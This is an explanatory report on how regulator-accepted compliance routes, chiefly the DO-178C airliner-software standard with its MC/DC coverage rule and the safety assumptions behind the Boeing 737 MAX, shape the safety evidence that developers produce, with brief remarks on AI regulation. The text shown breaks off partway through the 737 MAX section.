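# How officially accepted compliance routes shape the safety evidence AI developers produce

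## What an officially accepted compliance route is and how it steers evidence

Safety laws often state a goal without saying how a firm should show that it has met it. For example, an airliner's systems have to work safely, and the developer of a very capable AI model has to assess and reduce the risks it creates. Firms find it hard to plan around such broad goals. Regulators therefore commonly publish or endorse a document that sets out a method, a standard or a series of tests, and say in advance that they will accept the results as showing that a product or firm meets the legal requirement. Such a document offers an accepted compliance route.

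Aviation authorities have long used officially accepted compliance routes. In the European Union the practice goes back to 1985, when a policy called the New Approach limited product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards, according to a European Commission reply to the European Ombudsman. The EU's AI Act follows the same pattern, with standards for high-risk AI systems and a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models.

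Most routes are voluntary, but they strongly influence what firms do, because tests and documents cost money and a firm will mostly pay for evidence it expects the regulator to accept. This is useful when the accepted methods are good, but if they date from a time when nobody knew how to test the product well, firms may keep producing weak evidence for years. This risk is greater for AI than for most products because AI evaluation methods are new and change quickly.

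### The law, the route and the evidence

The US rules for large aeroplanes show the three layers. The legal requirement is a federal regulation, 14 CFR 25.1309, on equipment, systems and installations. The route is an advisory circular, AC 25.1309-1B, which the FAA, the US aviation regulator, publishes as non-binding guidance. The evidence is what the manufacturer submits, which might include reports of ground and flight tests and a fault tree analysis, which traces how failures of single parts could combine into a serious one.

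People can easily confuse an officially accepted compliance route with the law itself. After the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, a public inquiry recommended changes to Approved Document B, the government's fire-safety guidance under the Building Regulations. It wanted each section to carry a clear warning that following the guidance does not guarantee compliance with the Regulations. The UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026) listed that recommendation as accepted in full and still in progress.

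Evidence produced through an accepted route can also be invalid for a particular design. The FAA explains in a draft circular, *Means of Compliance Considerations*, that it approves the data an applicant submits, not the analytical technique behind them. It keeps no list of acceptable computer codes or standard formulas. Even when the technique is well established, the applicant has to show that the data are valid for the design under review. The FAA wrote the circular partly because it had found unsafe conditions where applicants reused earlier designs and data. Data that were sound for one aircraft can be wrong for the next if, for example, the designers have rerouted the flight controls.

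Safety evidence is all the tests, analyses, records and arguments that a firm offers to show that a product is safe enough. Some of it is process evidence, which shows that development followed prescribed steps. An example is a signed record that an independent engineer reviewed the test plan before testing began. Product evidence shows how the finished product behaves, for example through measurements from dropping a landing gear to see whether it withstands the impact.

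Both process evidence and test results can mislead. A team can follow every step and still build something dangerous, and a test can leave out the condition under which the product later hurts someone. Regulators can usually write down sensible steps well before anyone knows what test result should count as a pass, so an accepted route for a new technology will probably rely more on process evidence at first. A large part of the question about AI is whether its accepted routes will continue to do so.

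### What a firm gains by following a route

Routes differ mainly in who has to prove what. An FAA advisory circular does little to shift that burden and mostly gives the applicant predictability. The agency's list describes AC 25.1309-1B as giving "acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. The draft circular on means of compliance similarly says that conformity is voluntary and that the FAA will consider other means an applicant presents. Even when an applicant follows the circular, the FAA may ask for more substantiation if it learns of circumstances in which an applicant could do so and still break the regulation.

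EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, offers firmer assurance to organisations that follow its published means of compliance. According to EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)*, such an organisation is presumed to comply with the rules, and aviation authorities must recognise it as compliant. An organisation may propose an alternative, but it then loses the presumption. In fields such as air operations and aircrew licensing, it also needs the authority's approval before using the alternative.

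According to EASA's FAQ *What are alternative means of compliance (AltMoC)?*, an organisation that proposes an alternative to the accepted route bears the full burden of proof. Approval covers only that organisation, so a competitor that wants to use the same alternative has to submit its own application. Even small changes can count as alternatives, since EASA's criteria include changing the layout of a form in its published material, or adding or removing fields. An operator that wants its form to capture one extra piece of safety information might therefore need permission.

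For most other products sold in the EU, the route is a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support a particular law. A firm that follows one can gain a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume its product meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, stresses that this presumption starts only when the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a condition practitioners often miss, and that it extends only to the requirements named there. Firms can still use another standard or their own specification, but they must then show how it connects to the legal requirements, which Smith calls a heavier burden of proof.

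Smith also remarks that standards bodies could in theory adopt a standard that was gibberish, which makes the European Commission's check before citation important. The Commission says it checks whether a standard satisfies the law and the original request. The standards bodies are responsible for the technical content, which the Commission cannot rewrite. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object formally, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. Developers may also rely on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show compliance, but the code has a weaker status than a cited standard because it carries no presumption of conformity.

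British workplace law instead attaches the legal consequence to departing from the accepted route. Under section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, failing to follow an approved code of practice is not in itself an offence. But if prosecutors charge an employer with breaching a legal duty and prove that it did not follow a relevant provision of the code, the court takes the matter as proved unless the employer satisfies it that the duty was met in some other way. Section 17 contains no matching rule in favour of an employer who did follow the code. An employer that uses its own method therefore needs records good enough to persuade a criminal court, possibly years later. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, can approve codes that others have written, revise its own and withdraw approval, in each case after consultation.

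Texas has a narrower arrangement for AI, which summaries tend to overstate. The law firm Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* treats substantial compliance with the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US federal standards institute NIST, as a defence in its own right. The enacted text, in section 552.105 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), is awkwardly drafted but seems to offer a narrower defence. A defendant escapes liability if it discovers a violation through one of several channels. One is an internal review process, which counts only if the defendant substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the framework, or with another recognised framework. On that reading, a firm that follows NIST's document but never finds its own violation has no defence under this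 clause.

Testing is a separate channel in the same section, so a developer can earn the same protection through product evidence without following any framework. This includes red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The prohibitions mostly depend on intent, such as developing a system that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm. The NIST document is therefore closer here to a reward for firms that systematically look for their own mistakes than to a technical route for showing that a system is safe.

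These regimes also differ in when officials examine the evidence. An aircraft maker needs approval of its design, so the regulator sees the evidence before passengers board. In a British prosecution or a Texas enforcement action, officials may not look closely at a firm's evidence until they suspect a breach.

### Why a voluntary route becomes the usual one

A simple calculation shows how a firm can stick to the accepted method even when a cheaper one exists. The figures are invented. The accepted method costs 1.0 million to carry out, and the regulator has a 2% chance of rejecting the result. A new method costs 0.6 million, but the regulator has not seen it before and the chance of rejection is 20%. Rejection costs the firm 5 million in repeated work and lost sales. The expected costs are:

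- accepted method: 1.0 + (0.02 × 5) = 1.1 million
- new method: 0.6 + (0.20 × 5) = 1.6 million

The new method costs 40% less to run but still leaves the firm 0.5 million worse off in expectation. It becomes the better choice only if its chance of rejection falls below 10%, since at 10% its expected cost is 0.6 + (5 × 0.1) = 1.1 million, the same as the accepted method's. If the chances of rejection stay at 2% and 20%, the new method is better only when a rejection costs less than about 2.2 million, which might happen if the regulator let firms repair a weak submission quickly instead of starting again.

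The firm's calculation doesn't measure safety, so even if the new method found twice as many faults, the result would change only if those faults later cost the firm money. The new method might also be cheap because it is sloppy, in which case the regulator's caution does some good.

These costs also give each firm a reason to wait for another to try the new method. If the regulator comes to accept the method and the chance of rejection drops to 2%, each later use has an expected cost of 0.7 million, a saving of 0.4 million. But the firm that goes first bears the extra 0.5 million, so a firm with only one product to get approved would rather a competitor went first.

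There is decent evidence that firms feel this pressure. Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* draws on interviews with 135 people across eight areas of US regulation, including officials, industry lawyers, executives and NGO staff. US agency guidance is not legally binding, but Parrillo found that complaints about its binding effect in practice often had a factual basis. The pressure is strongest where a firm needs approval before it can act, the approval is valuable, and the agency's decision is uncertain and may be delayed. Firms under continuous monitoring expect to break some rule eventually, so they follow guidance to build goodwill. Compliance officers, whose numbers have grown, also have career reasons to stay on good terms with the agency. Where a firm faces enforcement after the fact, the cost of defending itself can add to the pressure to follow guidance, even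 if the firm expects to win.

Parrillo notes that these pressures vary a great deal between agencies and that officials seldom intend to coerce anyone. Agencies have legitimate reasons for refusing exceptions. A firm that receives one gains an advantage, its competitors protest or ask for the same treatment, and every request takes staff time. Parrillo proposes "principled flexibility", in which the agency explains each departure in writing and then allows the same departure in similar cases. In the invented example, that would let every firm reach the 0.7 million figure once one had done so. EASA's system partly does this. Authorities in the fields mentioned earlier must notify EASA of the alternatives they approve, and it may later adopt some as official means through its rulemaking process, but until then each organisation must apply separately.

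Interviews like these are good evidence about why firms conform, but they cannot show whether firms produced worse evidence than they otherwise would have.

### Lock-in, or room for better methods

Lock-in occurs when developers keep using a method because regulators accept it, even though a better one exists. The cost calculation is one cause. Another is that once a method is accepted, engineers train in it, suppliers build tools for it and reviewers learn where to look for mistakes, which makes it cheaper and less risky to choose next time. Meanwhile, the rival method gains no record with the regulator, so its chance of rejection stays high. References between standards can add to lock-in. Smith explains that when a harmonised standard makes a normative reference to another standard, meaning that its users cannot do without the second document, that document also becomes part of the route.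 Replacing one method may then mean revising several documents.

The enabling hypothesis starts from the same uncertainty but predicts that an accepted route improves the evidence. Without one, a firm has to guess what the regulator wants, and it may over-document everything or stay out of the market. With one, the firm can meet the basic demand at a known cost and spend what it saves on better tests. Shared methods also make results comparable. If ten firms run the same test, a regulator can spot an unusual result, and a researcher with a new test has a baseline to improve on. If each firm designs its own test, it is hard to tell whether a high score reflects a safe product or an easy test.

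Some of the best figures on how accepted routes help developers come from medical devices. Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first device of a new kind spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in approval at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) than those that followed. Stern estimated that such a delay cost more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Approval times had little to do with technological novelty but were related to published guidelines. An earlier version of the paper (Stern 2014), which covered approvals from 1977 to 2007, reported that approval times for later entrants fell by about 40% on average when formal guidance spelled out the content of an application and the evaluation procedure.

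That substantial effect suggests that an unsettled procedure slows a regulator more than an unfamiliar technology does. *How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process?*, a study of nanomedicine built around a 2007 FDA report, similarly found that regulatory uncertainty slowed the move from research to technical applications, particularly for emerging topics.

Still, Stern's figures can also support the lock-in view, because a long wait for pioneers and a short one for followers gives firms a reason to follow. Stern also found that financially constrained firms' share of pioneers was 25 to 52% lower than their share of followers, so the cost of going first appears to keep some firms from trying. More importantly, these studies measure speed and market entry, so they don't show whether the evidence improved. A quicker approval could rest on better evidence or on the same evidence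 in a tidier format.

Good support for lock-in would need a date by which a rival method was known to catch more faults or predict accidents better, and a long period afterwards in which firms kept submitting results from the old method. Continued use of the old method would not be enough by itself, because that method might still be the best available. The most persuasive case would be a firm that used the better method for its own engineering decisions but submitted results from the accepted one to the regulator, since doubts about the new method could hardly explain that choice.

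To test the enabling hypothesis, researchers could compare similar products or countries with and without an accepted route. If the hypothesis is right, firms with a route should run more tests beyond the minimum, new methods should be accepted sooner, and regulators should revise the route when results expose a weakness in it. Some of this can be counted. The FAA (2017) published a procedure by which makers of small aeroplanes can submit their own proposed means of compliance, and EASA keeps a public list of the alternatives that authorities have reported to it. Such records need careful interpretation, because a short list could mean either that the official method serves everyone well or that firms made the calculation described above and never applied.

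## Airliner software and the test-coverage rule in DO-178C

Aviation regulators have accepted successive versions of one industry standard for airliner software since the 1980s. RTCA, a US standards body, published the current version, DO-178C, in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes an equivalent text as ED-12C. Many engineers consider the standard's test-coverage rule for the most critical software expensive and not very effective. Researchers have tested that complaint on real code, so this case provides some direct measurements of how good the accepted evidence is, which studies of approval times cannot provide.

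### How the FAA and EASA accept the standard

The US rule on aeroplane systems, 14 CFR 25.1309, sets a safety goal but doesn't explain how to write or test code. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular usually called AC 20-115D, fills that gap by accepting DO-178C and four companion documents. A firm that uses the circular has to follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) closely matches the US circular. It allows an alternative method if the method ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it for the product.

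The amount of evidence depends on how much harm the software could do. Engineers work out what would happen if a function failed or did something nobody intended, and the worst outcome sets the software level, from A to E. The level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives the counts for the previous version, DO-178B, and DO-178C changed them only slightly.

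| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: could prevent continued safe flight and landing | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: a large reduction in safety margins | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor | 28 | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

A typical objective is to show that every requirement traces to code and to a test. For some objectives, someone independent of the development team must do the checking. The firm sends the regulator a small set of documents, including its plan and a summary of what it did, and makes the rest available on request.

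Most of this is process evidence. The test results in the records mainly show that the code matches its written requirements. DO-178C does not require an estimate of how often the software will fail in service.

Firms can also keep using the 1992 version, DO-178B. Under both regulators' documents, a developer with established DO-178B processes may apply them to entirely new software if the processes have no known deficiencies, the firm has already used them for certified software at the same level or higher, and it has not changed them significantly. The FAA still listed its circular as active in March 2026, so a qualifying firm could start a project that year under a 34-year-old standard.

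Under the condition about significant changes, a firm that greatly improves its old process is expected to move to DO-178C. This brings more firms onto the newer standard, but it also makes big improvements more expensive.

### Why regulators rely on process evidence

FAA guidance requires a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. Engineers usually translate this into a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Rushby describes one way to derive the figure, using a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, it has 100 such conditions. To keep the expected number of catastrophes over the fleet's life to about one, each condition can have a probability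 of at most 1 ÷ (10 million × 100), or one in a billion, per flight hour.

No practical test can demonstrate a rate that low. If software fails at random at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a billion, a tester needs a run so long that software failing at exactly that rate would survive it only 5% of the time:

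e^(−T ÷ 1,000,000,000) = 0.05

T = −ln(0.05) × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 3 billion hours

The software would have to run for about 340,000 years without a failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, this would take 34 years, and a change to the software would undermine the result.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA made the general argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a slightly different target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight, they calculated that a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure. They also examined two ways around the problem.

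One approach is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli found that developers would have to remove 23 bugs before the extrapolated rate met the target. Finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years, coincidentally the same as the figure above.

The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote on each output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, the chance that at least two fail together is only about three in a trillion. But that figure depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and coincident failures were much more common than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures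 are rare enough for an airliner would again require impossibly long tests.

Regulators therefore require more evidence of correctness where a failure would do more harm. Rushby points out a puzzle here: the safety targets are failure rates, but the objectives are about correctness, and it isn't obvious how more of one produces less of the other. Rushby favours an answer based on the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it would never suffer a safety failure however long it ran. Since perfect software never fails in this sense:

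P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Suppose, using invented figures, that careful development leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance that the software is imperfect, and that imperfect software would fail at most once in 100,000 hours. Multiplying the two gives a chance of failure of at most one in a billion per hour. Testing can support the second figure, since by the earlier formula it would take about 300,000 failure-free hours, or four months on 100 test rigs. The first figure is a judgement about how well the development process prevents and removes flaws. The argument depends on that judgement, so it matters a lot whether the steps in DO-178C find faults.

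### What the coverage rule requires

Under DO-178C, testers derive tests from the software's requirements, run them and measure how much of the code they exercised. For level A, the measure is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, define a condition as a true-or-false expression that cannot be broken into simpler ones, and a decision as the whole expression that controls what the program does next. MC/DC has four requirements:

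- the tests use every point of entry and exit in the program
- every decision comes out both true and false
- every condition within a decision comes out both true and false
- each condition changes the decision's outcome by itself while the other conditions stay fixed.

Take the decision "A and (B or C)". It might control an airliner's ground spoilers, panels on the wing that rise after landing to help the aircraft slow down. A could mean that the pilot has armed the spoilers, B that the left wheels are carrying weight, and C that the right wheels are. The three conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests satisfy MC/DC:

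| Test | A | B | C | Deploy spoilers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A but have different outcomes, so they show that A independently affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. For a decision with n separate conditions, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests, while exhaustive testing needs 2^n. With 10 conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

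A weaker measure, condition/decision coverage, does not require tests to show that each condition independently affects the outcome. Two tests would satisfy it here, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. If a programmer typed "A and (B and C)" by mistake, both tests would pass, but the spoilers would stay down when the aircraft touched down on only one side. Test 1 in the table exposes the mistake.

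MC/DC can't reveal a condition that everyone forgot. If the spoilers should also have waited until the engines were idling, testing combinations of A, B and C would not show it. The measure is also of little use for a neural network, whose behaviour depends mainly on learned numbers and very little on branches in its code. Even for ordinary code, full coverage shows only that the tests exercised the logic in a certain way. Researchers have to find out by experiment how many faults those tests would catch.

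### Whether MC/DC testing finds faults

Dupuy and Leveson tried MC/DC on about 6,000 lines of C code that controlled the orientation of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite. They ran functional tests based on the specification, measured which code those tests had missed, and wrote more tests to reach MC/DC. The missed code mostly handled errors such as faulty sensor readings. Most of the extra tests showed the software worked, but some found mistakes. For example, the code for handling a bad magnetometer reading would have crashed because a programmer had never set one of its pointers.

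A subtler mistake involved the satellite's solar paddles. An early version of the software used a single bit to record whether they were deployed or stowed. A later version used four bits, one for each paddle, but parts of the code still checked for the old value. As a result, the software used the wrong mass distribution for the satellite when the paddles were out. The functional tests had not revealed the mistake because it affected the satellite's movement so little.

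Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of all testing time, though Dupuy and Leveson judged that a weaker coverage measure would have taken nearly as much. Only 11% of the decisions in the code contained more than one condition, and for the rest, MC/DC is the same as testing both outcomes of the decision. The study therefore supports checking coverage in general more than it supports MC/DC in particular. It did find one problem that weaker measures could have missed, but that problem would have caused no damage. Dupuy and Leveson call their study a single data point, and it had no comparison group, so nobody knows what the testers would have found if they had spent the same hours differently.

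Fifteen years later, Gay, Staats and colleagues, in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, compared tests generated to satisfy coverage with random tests. They used seven systems: four from the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. They made 250 faulty copies of each system, each with one deliberate mistake. A tool called a model checker then searched for inputs that would satisfy MC/DC. They trimmed these tests into small sets with the same coverage and compared them with random sets of equal size. The table gives the median share of faults found when the tester checks only the system's outputs, the most likely practice in industry.

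| System | Tests generated for MC/DC | Random tests of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% |
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, dosing | 31.6% | 11.3% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% |

On all four avionics systems, the tests aimed at the official measure did worse than random ones. Gay and colleagues attribute this partly to the tool, which tends to produce very short tests that change a few inputs and leave the rest at their default values. Such a test can exercise a faulty condition without the mistake reaching an output, where someone could notice it. Random tests were longer and varied every input, but they failed on the other three systems because large parts of those systems become active only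 after a specific sequence of inputs, which random testing rarely produces.

The infusion pump software also came in an older version with real faults. When testers checked only the outputs of the dosing part, 1.8% of the MC/DC tests failed, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. Many of the real faults were omissions, which tests based on the code's structure are poorly suited to finding. For example, the software had no way to handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion.

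These results count against letting a tool write tests to meet the coverage target, but under DO-178C, testers are meant to write tests from the requirements and then use coverage to find gaps. Gay and colleagues also tested something closer to this practice. They took a large pool of random tests and selected small sets that preserved the pool's MC/DC coverage. On the avionics systems, these sets found between 1% and 7% more faults than random sets of the same size, although the smallest of those gains could have been due to chance. Like the HETE-2 study, this modest benefit suggests that coverage helps testers notice what they have missed.

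Testers can reach the same coverage figure whether they generate tests directly to meet the coverage requirement or use coverage only to check tests they already have. Gay and colleagues expect some testers to generate tests directly because it is cheaper, and they say that using coverage only as a check depends on the tester's honesty. A regulator who looked only at the coverage report could therefore miss a decline in the quality of the tests.

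They also tried a stricter measure, observable MC/DC, which requires each condition's effect to reach an output. On the first cockpit display system, tests generated for it found 90.5% of the seeded faults, compared with 18.6% for ordinary MC/DC. But the stricter tests are harder to generate, and they did much worse than random tests at finding the real faults in the pump's alarm software. So regulators could reasonably want more evidence before replacing the older rule.

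### The safety record and its critics

Many engineers who had to use MC/DC were critical of it. The US National Research Council's report *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites a survey in which 59% of respondents said MC/DC testing rarely revealed errors and another 12% said it never did. In the same survey, 76% found its cost and time substantial or nearly prohibitive, and 76% said approving authorities were inconsistent. One evaluator might accept work that another would criticise at length, and the standard was too imprecise to settle the disagreement.

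The Council's most serious evidence comes from German and Mooney's 2001 study of software that had already passed at level A or level B. They found no discernible difference between the two levels in the number of anomalies left in the code, and some of the anomalies were serious safety defects. The levels differ mainly in that level A requires MC/DC. The Council took the result to suggest that the MC/DC rule, at least as those developers had applied it, did little to help find the serious defects that remained.

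That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. Level A software might be more complex than level B software, in which case equal numbers of remaining defects could mean that the extra testing had removed some. A firm comparison would need similar programs that differed only in whether their developers had used MC/DC. The surveyed engineers' impressions also have a weakness, because a test that rarely finds an error can still be worthwhile if the error would bring down an aircraft.

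Defenders of the standard can point to the safety record of airliner software. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. Software had also made flying safer by warning pilots who were about to fly into the ground, a kind of accident that used to cause half of all aviation deaths. The record has been harder to summarise since the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software played a central part.

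The National Research Council accepted that avionics software had done well, at least compared with fields such as medical devices, but replied that a good record does not show that each required process is necessary or worth its cost. Rushby's own account supports that reply, since it offers several explanations besides the standard. Investigators study accidents and incidents carefully, designs change slowly, and a few experienced companies do most of the work. The FAA also authorises manufacturers' engineers to carry out much of the oversight, and they may know a system better than an outside reviewer would. These factors operate together with the standard, so the overall record can't show how much MC/DC contributes. It does give regulators good reason to be careful about dropping any part of a combination that has worked.

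### How mathematical proof entered the route

Formal methods use mathematics to prove that software has a given property, and for some purposes they can replace tests. They can also cover cases that tests miss. The HETE-2 software contained a function that limited the torque on a wheel in both directions, but the functional tests never reached the negative limit. A proof that the output always stays within the limits would cover both directions and every value in between.

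DO-178B already allowed alternative methods if the applicant could show that they met the intent of an objective. Rushby explains that this was hard in practice because the standard did not state the intent of most objectives. MC/DC testing seems to serve at least three purposes. It makes testers exercise the code thoroughly. It forces engineers to write detailed requirements, because tests drawn from vague ones won't reach every branch. It also exposes unreachable code, which Dupuy and Leveson found and removed from the satellite software. An applicant whose new method matched only the thoroughness of MC/DC could lose the other two benefits without anyone noticing.

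Airbus used proof before the standard explicitly provided for it. In the 2000s, the company adopted a tool called Caveat for some of the A380's software. Engineers wrote down precisely what each small function should do, and the tool helped them prove that the code did it for every permitted input. Airbus could then leave out the corresponding unit tests, which check functions one at a time. Regulators had to consider such methods project by project, with guidance written for each technique.

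The formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, DO-333, turned that case-by-case practice into a published route. It allows proof to satisfy some objectives otherwise met through reviews or tests, although some testing is still necessary on the type of computer used in the aircraft. It also deals with part of the problem Rushby described. When proof replaces testing, developers do not have to report MC/DC for that part of the work. The supplement instead makes explicit much of what the coverage rule had been doing, by requiring developers to show that the proofs cover each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete and that the code contains nothing unintended.

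The route did make room for a better method, but slowly, with almost 20 years between DO-178B and DO-178C. Regulators also favour settled questions when they revise their own documents. When EASA proposed the joint update that led to the 2017 texts, it said the agencies had selected "non-complex, non-controversial and mature subjects". That is sensible for a document a whole industry relies on, but it means someone else has to bring a new method to maturity first.

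Airbus was well placed to do that, because a large manufacturer can spread the cost of a new method over many aircraft programmes. It is still the best-known user of proof in place of unit tests, and most airborne software still seems to depend mainly on testing. Proof requires precise specifications, suitable tools and engineers who know how to use them, while most firms already own test equipment that they would need anyway. The transition rules are another obstacle. A firm that stays with its DO-178B processes can use formal methods only if the FAA accepted its process for doing so on an earlier certified project. A newcomer to proof therefore has to adopt DO-178C and DO-333 together, which makes a small trial more expensive.

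### The Overarching Properties proposal

A more radical idea is to stop listing activities and state directly what a finished system has to be like. The National Research Council had recommended something similar in 2007, when it called for developers to make explicit claims about what makes their software dependable and to support them with evidence. In the following decade, an FAA-backed group with members from industry and NASA developed the Overarching Properties. An applicant would have to show that a system has three of them:

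- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete compared with what people actually want from the system.
- **Correctness:** the system does what its defined behaviour requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

In the spoiler example, forgetting to check the engines would be a failure of intent. Typing "and" instead of "or" would be a failure of correctness. Leftover code from an earlier design would be a failure of innocuity if it could interfere with the spoilers. An applicant could support the claim of correctness with MC/DC testing, proof, or a method that does not exist yet. A firm could propose a new technique that no longer needed its own supplement first.

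But the applicant would have to explain why the evidence is enough. The committee that wrote DO-178C did most of that reasoning, and Rushby notes that such committees generally don't record their safety argument. In a 2015 NASA presentation, *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain*, Holloway warned of "grave dangers" in emphasising evidence over argument. A long file of test results can look convincing even if nobody has explained how it supports the claim that the aircraft is safe.

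Written arguments can also be poor. Rushby cites the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in 2006. An independent review found no value in its safety case, a document that sets out the claims, evidence and argument for a system's safety. A fixed list of objectives at least sets a minimum standard that inexperienced firms and overworked reviewers can check. Assessing a new argument for each product takes more expertise, and the inconsistency that engineers reported under DO-178B could easily get worse if the text evaluators applied were even less detailed.

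This helps explain why the proposal has had much less practical effect than DO-333. It has been used largely in research and trial applications, and neither the FAA nor EASA included it among the documents they recognised for airborne software in 2017. A firm that already has DO-178C processes, tools and trained staff has little reason to bear the cost of being the first to use the proposal for ordinary software. The proposal is more attractive for systems that fit DO-178C badly, because the DO-178C route is expensive or unavailable for them anyway.

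## The Boeing 737 MAX and accepted assumptions about pilots

The evidence DO-178C requires depends on how much harm a software failure could do. Engineers judge that harm earlier, in a system safety assessment, and their judgement can depend on what they expect pilots to do. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it assumed that pilots would quickly correct any unwanted movement by an automatic trim function called MCAS. FAA guidance supported that assumption, and Boeing tested it without the alarms that a real fault would set off. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after MCAS responded to false sensor readings, and 346 people died.

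### How expected pilot action lowers a grade

Under 14 CFR 25.1309, the worse a failure's effects, the less often it may happen. Boeing followed the FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1A, 1988) to show that the MAX met this rule. Engineers first list the ways each function could fail, including by acting when it should not. They then grade how badly each failure would affect the aircraft and the people on board. Finally, they show that each failure is rare enough for its grade, using anything from the service record of similar equipment to a fault tree with numerical probabilities.

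The 1988 circular had three grades of failure severity, but Boeing used four. The FAA's 2024 revision, *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B), has the same four and a fifth for failures with no effect on safety.

| Grade | Effect on the crew | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work, or conditions that make the crew less efficient | About 1 in 100,000 |
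| Hazardous | Too much work or distress to perform tasks reliably | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Death or incapacitation, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

A manufacturer could lower a failure's severity grade by assuming that pilots would respond correctly. The 1988 circular allowed this assumption if the manufacturer's evaluation found that the crew could overcome the failure in the time available, without exceptional skill or strength and without neglecting other safety tasks. The FAA considered it infeasible to estimate the probability of crew error numerically, so the assessment in effect treated it as zero.

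Suppose a failure graded "major" happens once in 100,000 flight hours, the highest rate allowed for that grade, and one crew in 100 fails to recover from it. The aircraft would then crash once in 10 million flight hours, which is 100 times the limit for catastrophic failures. To stay within that limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail to recover.

Simulator trials could expose a badly wrong assumption. If one crew in 100 would fail, about 300 trials with crews who didn't expect the fault would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Confirming a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. That is impractical, though far less so than testing software directly, which would take billions of hours.

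The grade also affects the design. The FAA generally did not accept a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophic outcome, however rare that failure was. If Boeing had graded unwanted MCAS operation as catastrophic, it could hardly have let one faulty sensor trigger MCAS.

### What Boeing assumed and tested

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they could push the nose up when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, was high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It relied on one sensor to measure the angle of attack. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. The FAA's later review (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as separate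 safety issues.

Boeing's reasoning about pilots appears in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator. Boeing made four assumptions, which it used for flight controls on all its models:

- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
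- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by re-trimming.
- Trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised.

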